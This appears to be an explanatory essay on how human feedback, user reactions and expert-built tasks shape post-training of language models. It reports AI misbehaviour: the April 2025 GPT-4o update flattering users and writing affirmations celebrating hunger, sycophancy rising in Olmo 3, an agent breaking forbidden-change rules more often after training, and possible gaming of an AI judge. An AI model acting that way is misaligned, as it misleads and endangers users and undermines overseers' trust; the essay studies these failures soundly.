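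The Qwen Team had more success with programmers. *The Verification Horizon* describes 125,528 recorded conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the company doing their normal work. An AI judge labelled the user's reaction in each of 535,737 rounds as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether each reaction was fair, because users sometimes reject work that did exactly what they asked.

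Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next request. If each conversation had one opening request, the data contained roughly 82,000 rejections and 14,000 approvals. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the rejections and misunderstandings for 21.1%.

The team could have trained a reward model on these reactions, but expected the model in training to exploit its mistakes. It compared three ways of learning directly from the conversations instead. The simplest was to imitate everything the assistant had done. Another was to imitate approved work slightly more strongly and rejected work slightly less. The third, Span-KTO, imitates neutral work but makes approved stretches of work more likely and rejected ones less likely. It gives each of those stretches, or spans, a reward:

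span reward = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

Suppose an engineer rejected a change to a file. If training doubles the probability of that change, the span reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and if training halves it, the reward is −0.69. With the simplest settings, the loss for a rejected span is −sigmoid(−span reward), which is −0.33 in the first case and −0.67 in the second. Training minimises the loss, so it makes the rejected change less likely. For an approved span, the sign inside the sigmoid is reversed.

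Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. Compared with simple imitation, it raised the score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 62.3% to 67.4% on OctoBench, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The score on SWE-bench Pro also rose. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, the company's own software benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The three SWE-bench benchmarks are public, although the paper's introduction calls all five internal.

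When the model still failed a task, it also wasted less effort and explained the problem better, according to an AI judge. Removing rejected work from the imitation data lowered the average SWE-bench score from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a rejected attempt still contains a lot of sound code.

All three methods learned from the same conversations, so these results are good evidence that reactions contain information that the conversations alone don't. The results don't show how the method compares with reinforcement learning on tests. The users were senior engineers, so the company was in effect collecting expert judgement without paying extra for it. Reactions from beginners might be much less useful.

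### What users reveal and what they miss

User feedback is especially useful because nobody has to imagine the cases beforehand. An event that occurs once in a million suggestions happens about 400 times a day in Cursor Tab. If a company keeps its refunds in a separate file, its programmers will correct a model that ignores them, and their corrections supply both the edge case and the right answer. Dong and colleagues expect access to such cases to become a major competitive advantage, because most company-specific knowledge never appears in public text.

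But user feedback includes few ratings of rare cases. A trap that appears in 1 of every 10,000 interactions comes up 100 times a day for an assistant with a million daily requests. If users rate only 0.1% of replies, as with Meta's hearts, the developer gets on average one rating for that trap every ten days. That rating has little influence on an update averaged over a huge number of ordinary cases.

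Developers can give unusual cases more weight, but they first have to distinguish them from noise. Tencent's pipeline keeps fewer of the edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, because many of these are large blocks of pasted code. Others will be edge cases that the model needs to learn.

Users also can't correct errors they don't notice. Anna, the condo owner in Surge AI's tax benchmark, might well have given a thumbs-up to the answer that left out her 2027 deadline. If she then missed the deadline, the developer could use her tax bill as feedback, but only after she had paid it. Experts can leave mistakes in place too. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround that shouldn't serve as an example.

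Some user reactions are misleading. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from real conversations, reports that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with attempts to bypass its safety rules. The Qwen judge's fairness label can help, but the judge has to recognize when the user is wrong, which is hardest where expertise matters most.

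### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how badly ratings can mislead when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

OpenAI trained such updates on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

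An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply wins until w reaches 40%, and after that the flattering one does. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

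OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The designers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's vague doubts against good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

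The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

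In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live comparison looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for users, and decided to give hands-on testing more weight.

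The episode is good evidence for having experts audit a model before release, because a few experienced people sensed a problem that the automatic tests and users' ratings had missed. It is much weaker evidence that experts have to score outputs during training. Their objection was too vague to use as a reward, and OpenAI doesn't report how often similar doubts about other updates were unfounded. An automatic test for sycophancy might also have caught the problem if the release process had included one.

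Complaints and early usage by ordinary users helped OpenAI notice the sycophancy within days, so the episode doesn't show that they can't recognise it. But a thumbs-up records only the first impression of a reply, and flattery that is pleasant at first can become irritating after a few days.

### Learning from consequences

A developer could wait for real outcomes instead of relying on first impressions. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that models should learn mainly from such outcomes. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores a proposal before anyone has tried it. If a model finds a strategy that is better than the expert realises, it gets a low reward and learns to avoid the strategy, so the expert's understanding limits what the model can learn.

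The proposed alternative is a grounded reward, which measures what an action caused. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from sleep and resting heart rate. People can still provide the reward, but they report results instead of predicting them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake could say whether it was good, instead of an expert judging it from the recipe.

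Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows how far a model can go beyond human examples when checking is fast and complete. Silver and Sutton report no comparable result for sales, health or education, where consequences take longer to appear and are much harder to attribute.

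Sales could in principle settle a disagreement between designers about a landing page. But if 2.0% of visitors buy from one page and 2.2% from another, detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 80,000 visitors per page, or about 640,000 for a group of eight attempts. Training can tolerate this noise, but each visitor still provides very little information.

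The company can assign visitors to pages at random, so that a holiday or a discount affects all pages equally. It is much harder to isolate the effect of individual advice, because Anna's profit depends on the housing market as well as on what the assistant told her. Dong and colleagues expect difficulty working out which of many suggestions contributed to the final result in long software projects. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict than hearts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world results take time, and suggest that this could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

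A score is also a slow way to learn some things. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that models need to learn from real outcomes but adds that people also learn from one another through language. An assistant might need many failed audits to discover that it should subtract refunds, when an accountant could tell it so.

Even with fast and reliable measurements, someone has to choose which consequences count. A fake countdown timer might increase sales on a landing page, but the company might judge it a failure if it also counted returned goods, complaints and customers who never come back. Han and colleagues at Meta faced a similar choice, and they say that picking a signal often starts with "vibes". They then checked which signals correlated with users staying active into a second week. A 10-point increase in the share of replies that received hearts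 was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, although contented users may be more likely both to send hearts and to stay.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. In their proposal, a user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then says how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. This could let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning, as already happens with rubrics.

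However, this design makes user satisfaction the top-level goal, the same signal that misled OpenAI. A fitness assistant could learn to choose measurements that make users feel successful without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a faulty reward step by step when they notice harm, but admit this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes strongly disagrees that Silver and Sutton already know, even in outline, how to make powerful AI systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

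The proposal also assumes that the user should choose the goal. For a landing page, the user is the company, but the page mostly affects its customers.

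## What people still supply to post-training

Users give feedback for free, but developers also pay for a great deal of human work. Technical reports on new models describe some of this work. Outsiders have to infer the rest from prices, contracts and sellers' announcements.

### What published recipes disclose

Developers that release their models often withhold the training data. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. The developers released the model's weights in 24 cases, but all or most of the data in only 10. Lambert also warns that developers may use a technique without mentioning it, so the absence of human data from a report isn't evidence that none was used.

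DeepSeek reports needing very little human judgement. For work that simple rules can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model, which takes extensive human annotation to train, with an AI judge that follows rubrics. The model being trained acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The paper credits this arrangement with better results from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't specify how many annotations were used or who wrote the rubrics. NVIDIA, which offers the model through its service, lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". A model that marks its own work can't easily detect its own blind spots, so the human annotations may matter more than one would expect from so few.

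*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more human work, mostly writing rather than scoring. Annotation companies helped build maths and science problems, including some that require external tools. Experts wrote responses to serve as examples of style, because training only on model-generated text tended to produce verbose, formulaic answers. People also helped filter the role-playing examples. The rewards come from rules, reward models and AI judges.

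The GLM team kept mainly maths and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This is an easy way to tell a hard problem from a faulty one. But a developer whose own model is the strongest available can't use this method, and may need a person to attempt the problem instead.

NVIDIA still uses RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an AI judge trained on HelpSteer3 (a public collection of human preferences), on votes from a website where users compare chatbots, and on synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports adding "newly collected preference data" but doesn't give the amount.

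The newer report allows a rough estimate of how much the RLHF matters. NVIDIA trained several specialist versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super, including one for chat that was trained mostly through RLHF. It then trained a single student model from all of them. For each response the student wrote, NVIDIA used the specialist for that kind of prompt to determine which words should have been more or less likely. The batch sizes imply that about 15,400 of the 56,300 prompts in this stage, or 27%, went to the RLHF-trained specialist. Human preferences therefore still shape a substantial part of a current model, although the share of prompts doesn't show how many judgements NVIDIA collected.

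The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 without human comparisons at the stage where developers traditionally used them. At that stage, the model learns through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that nobody has to judge the pairs if one answer is clearly worse by design, for example because a weaker model wrote it. The gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

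*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs made this way, 125,000 that relied on GPT-4.1's judgement, and 10,000 from longer conversations. It reports that sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after this stage, and that later training on verifiable rewards didn't undo the increase. Pairs based only on the quality gap led to more sycophancy than those GPT-4.1 judged. No person rated these pairs, so replacing human raters doesn't necessarily get rid of sycophancy, even though it was natural to blame people's thumbs-up ratings after the GPT-4o episode.

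The Qwen Team trained its coding agents directly on users' conversations to avoid using a reward model, which it argues in *The Verification Horizon* would reduce users' varied and half-stated wishes to a "lossy proxy".

| Model | Human judgements | Tasks and text from people | AI feedback | Program checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A "minimal set", number undisclosed | Authors of the rubrics undisclosed | The model judges itself | Rules and test cases |
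| *GLM-5* | Filtering of role-play examples | Problems from annotation companies, expert-written responses; quantities undisclosed | AI judges and reward models | Rules and tests |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | New preference data, quantity undisclosed | Past programming-competition problems | AI judges, generated tasks, answers from other models | Tests and known answers |
| *Olmo 3* | None in the preference pairs | Existing prompts | GPT-4.1 for about half the pairs | Verifiable rewards in the final stage |
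| Qwen's coding agents | Reactions of software engineers | Merged pull requests | AI judges for reactions and web pages | Unit tests |

The table leaves out the strongest models because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep much more of their training private. Even OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update gave no weights or quantities for its rewards.

### Judgement borrowed from other models

Some of what these reports call AI feedback may be older human feedback passed on through other models. NVIDIA used the open-weight model *Kimi K3* (2026) to write many of the maths and science solutions used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the mathematical proofs, and Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models supplied new chat responses. Any human preferences that shaped those models also reach the models trained on their outputs, without anyone paying to collect them again.

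A recipe that includes no human judgements can still depend on those another company bought, so open models are weak evidence of how little human input a leading developer could manage with. A company that trains on the answers of stronger models can spend less on experts as long as another company is ahead of it. The leader can reuse its own earlier models, but they can't provide examples of work better than its own.

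### Leaving out human preferences

Experiments that remove the human data are more informative than lists of the data used in training. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preferences at the same price rather than in the same quantity.

The researchers estimated the price of a human comparison at $1.30, based on what crowdworkers had cost in an earlier project. To make a synthetic comparison, a small language model played a randomly chosen type of user, wrote a conversation and produced two possible replies. A larger model compared the replies 32 times, and its majority verdict became the label. This cost about 1 cent per pair for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. The researchers then trained three small open models on each kind of data, and an AI judge compared their answers with reference answers.

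For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, human data never outperformed synthetic data. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more data didn't help or did slight harm. With $13,000 worth of human data, two of the three models beat the best result from synthetic data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Llama 3.1, for example, reached a win rate on summaries of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

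Small amounts of human data could also do harm. An untrained Qwen model beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on $300 worth of human comparisons, it beat them only 20% of the time, and it needed about $7,800 worth to return to its starting rate. Runs that split a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data almost always did worse than runs that used only the better kind.

Price explains most of the difference on helpfulness. The 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000, while $100 buys about as many synthetic ones. For the two models that overtook the synthetic results, a human pair was therefore at least as useful as a synthetic one but cost about 130 times as much.

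In summarization, human-labeled pairs did worse than a similar number of synthetic ones, so price can't explain the difference. The human labels come from a dataset published in 2020, and training involved imitating the preferred summaries as well as learning from the comparisons. The weaker result may therefore be due to the older models that wrote the summaries rather than the people who compared them.

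The study is good evidence that developers can do without crowdworkers for ordinary chat preferences, at least in small models. The AI judge that measured success might favour AI-labelled data, though in a check of only 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two of the paper's authors about as often as they agreed with each other. The study is little evidence about experts, since a crowdworker paid $1.30 can choose the friendlier of two replies but can't tell whether a tax return is right. Human labels also don't guarantee quality, since one widely used collection of human preferences did much worse than another, even after standard cleaning.

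### What expert-built tasks add

Surge AI has tested the kind of human work it sells on NVIDIA's newest open model. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five versions of the model, each on a different set of expert-built tasks, and no person scored the attempts.

| Training tasks | What the experts supplied | Grader | Example of the change |
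| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | A request to change a real project | Hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro V2: 86.9% to 92.1% |
| Detailed instructions | A request and yes-or-no criteria | AI judge | MultiChallenge: 58.3% to 66.6% |
| Office tools | A request inside a simulated company, with required results and forbidden changes | AI judge | AutomationBench: 14.8% to 27.5% |
| Charts | An answer to a question about a professional chart | AI judge | ChartMuseum: 79.4% to 85.8% |
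| Documents | Criteria with the expected values | AI judge | GDP.pdf: 10.4% to 24.2% |

The trained versions improved on all twelve main benchmarks by 4.5 to 13.8 points, although the gain on one programming test could be due to chance. Some of the learning also carried over to other tasks, as the version trained on questions about documents gained 8 points on AutomationBench, which tests office work with software tools it had never used in training.

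That result also shows why the experts' list of forbidden changes matters. AutomationBench tasks come with rules, and although the document-trained version got better at getting things done, it broke at least one rule on 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7% before training. The version trained on office tools lost reward whenever it changed something it shouldn't have, and the share of tasks on which it broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. It also learned to look around before acting. The share of tasks on which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74% to 41%.

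The experiment also shows that people's specifications can be wrong, and that AI can audit them just as people can audit AI judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude agents reviewed the rubrics for GDP.pdf, a benchmark Surge itself had built and published. They judged that 49 criteria were broken and 27 others needed a clearer instruction. Correcting the rubrics raised the measured gain from 13.8 to 18.6 points.

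Mehta and Chen compare each version only with the model before training, so their results show that expert-built tasks work, but not that they work better than tasks written by a model. The same AI judge that gave rewards in training also scored several of the tests, in some cases with the same instructions, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well with that judge. This can't explain all of the improvement, since programs check the results on AutomationBench and the programming tests. However, the chart-trained version improved very little without its software tools, and the software-trained version scored slightly lower than the original model on the older SWE-bench Verified.

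### What developers buy

The market for tasks is mostly private. Barber and Denain got their figures from interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, and from press reports.

| Item | Typical price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
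| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | About 4–5 times the ordinary price |

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is a lot for a young industry but small next to computing costs. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 at around $19 billion.

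Companies that used to sell labels, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments too. One founder said their advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could by hiring people itself. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers.

Mercor has bought Deeptune, which spent two years recreating hundreds of office applications for AI agents to practise in. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts but doesn't say how many are working at any one time. By comparison, OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

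Mercor now also sells to companies that want to adapt an open model to their own work. Foody argues that a model lacks two kinds of knowledge, how a job is done in general and how a particular company does it. A better model is less able to supply the second kind. It might work out how most firms prepare a sales report, but not that a particular finance director wants refunds on a separate line, unless someone has told it or written the preference down.

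### Why experts write tasks instead of marking attempts

Suppose a developer pays an expert $1,000 for a task and its grader. The model makes 16 attempts at the task on each of 40 passes through the training data, or 640 attempts in all. Forty passes is not extreme, since Lambert notes that training on verifiable rewards can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. The expert's work then costs

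$1,000 / 640 ≈ $1.56 per score

before the cost of running the grader. If an expert who earns $111 an hour instead spent 15 minutes marking each attempt, every score would cost $27.75. Marking all 640 would take 160 hours and cost $17,760. It would also slow down training, because the model would have to wait four hours for one expert to mark each group of 16.

The saving depends on reusing the task:

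| Price of the task | Cost per score, 16 attempts | Cost per score, 640 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $12.50 | $0.31 |
| $1,000 | $62.50 | $1.56 |
| $2,000 | $125.00 | $3.13 |
| $20,000 | $1,250.00 | $31.25 |

A $1,000 task becomes cheaper than marking by hand after 36 attempts. The rare $20,000 task needs about 720, so at 640 attempts it would still cost slightly more than marking by hand. This is one reason to reserve such prices for tasks that the developer will use heavily or that nobody could mark in 15 minutes.

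People therefore move from scoring to specifying, even if they score better than the automatic grader. An hour spent on a task improves hundreds of scores, while an hour of marking produces four. Some human checking is still affordable. Having an expert read six of the 640 attempts at a task would add $167, or 26 cents per score. Over a thousand tasks, experts would read 6,000 attempts, which should be enough to expose any common exploit.

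The argument applies to expensive judgement. A crowdworker's comparison costs $1.30, which is already less than $1.56, so writing elaborate tasks to replace such comparisons saves nothing. Human scoring of simple preferences became uneconomic because an AI judge costs only a cent or two per pair.

### What the work now involves

At $111 an hour, a $1,000 task pays for at most nine hours of work, and less after the supplier takes its share. That work includes writing rubrics as well as grading with them, as Gold reported of experts at Mercor.

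For the sales report, an accountant might proceed like this:

1. Choose a ledger that current models are likely to get wrong, for example because one region changes currency in the middle of the quarter.
2. Write the request as a real manager would, without mentioning the currency.
3. State the correct total, or the range to accept if more than one exchange rate is reasonable.
4. List what must not change, such as the original ledger.
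5. Read several attempts by a current model, and fix the criteria wherever the score looks wrong.

Mehta and Chen's tasks specify accepted ranges for the charts, expected values for the document questions, and forbidden changes for the office tasks.

Task writers also benefit from knowing what models find difficult. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being very good at prompting matter more for writing tasks than knowing machine learning. A researcher suggested that a heavy user of a coding agent might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. Others looked for people who had product sense or had created benchmarks that other people use. An excellent accountant who has barely used a model could therefore write tasks that are realistic but far too easy.

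Suppliers need supervisors as well as experts. One researcher described motivating contractors and controlling quality as "the grunt work", and worried about how to make sure they weren't just having a language model write the tasks. A developer that unknowingly paid for model-written tasks would get poor value for money and would also get the model's blind spots.

People also read samples of what automatic systems produce. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models whose pre-training used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of it unverified. The team built a tool that displays documents at random, and found that reading them was one of the most valuable things it did in preparing the data because it uncovered many faults in the data pipelines. Reading a random sample is just as useful in post-training for finding a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

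Good tasks can take much longer than nine hours to make. The maintainers who built FrontierCode for Cognition spent over 40 hours on each task. At $111 an hour, that is more than $4,400, over twice the top of the usual price range of $200 to $2,000. Much of what developers buy in that range must therefore be simpler or cover fewer of the standards that experts leave unstated.

### Does the spending show dependence?

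Foody writes that as models improve, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". His claim alone is weak evidence, because he was announcing an investment in a company that sells such knowledge. It is more persuasive that model developers keep paying for experts, even though they would save money without them and can test the alternatives in private.

But developers might keep paying for human tasks even if these were only moderately better than generated ones. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Suppose an expert's task costs $2,000 and a generated one $200. With computing included, the totals are $4,400 and $2,600, so the expert's task is worth buying if it teaches the model about 1.7 times as much. As long as computing makes up most of the total cost,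 developers could spend heavily on experts even if generated tasks were more than half as good.

An experiment could settle this more directly than a revenue figure. A developer could train one model on expert-built tasks and another on generated tasks, spend the same total on each, including computing, and have independent experts judge both. Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison for crowdworkers' preferences but didn't count the cost of training. The closest published comparison for expert work is a small one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as physicians' criteria. Developers may have run larger tests, but they have a commercial reason not to publish the results.

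The human work that developers buy today could also help replace the people who do it. A rubric generator can learn from every expert-written rubric, and every expert's verdict can train or test an AI judge, as the designers' votes did for Zhu and colleagues. Similarly, once Deeptune's engineers have recreated an accounting program, a model can write new tasks inside it. A developer that expected to stop needing experts in three years might therefore sensibly buy more of their work now.

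So far, though, automation has increased the demand for experts. When graders became cheap, each well-written task became more valuable because a developer could use it hundreds of times. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If the replacements have to be harder than anything the model can already do reliably, writing them may take better experts. This supports Foody's view that demand for experts follows the frontier of what models can do, at least until models can write and check those harder tasks themselves.

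Suppliers' revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much human work goes into training. Barber and Denain report that AI developers have been moving more of this work to their own staff, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Mercor's revenue could therefore fall while experts worked just as many hours. If software did more of what customers pay for, revenue could also rise while experts worked fewer hours. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its own employees' salaries.
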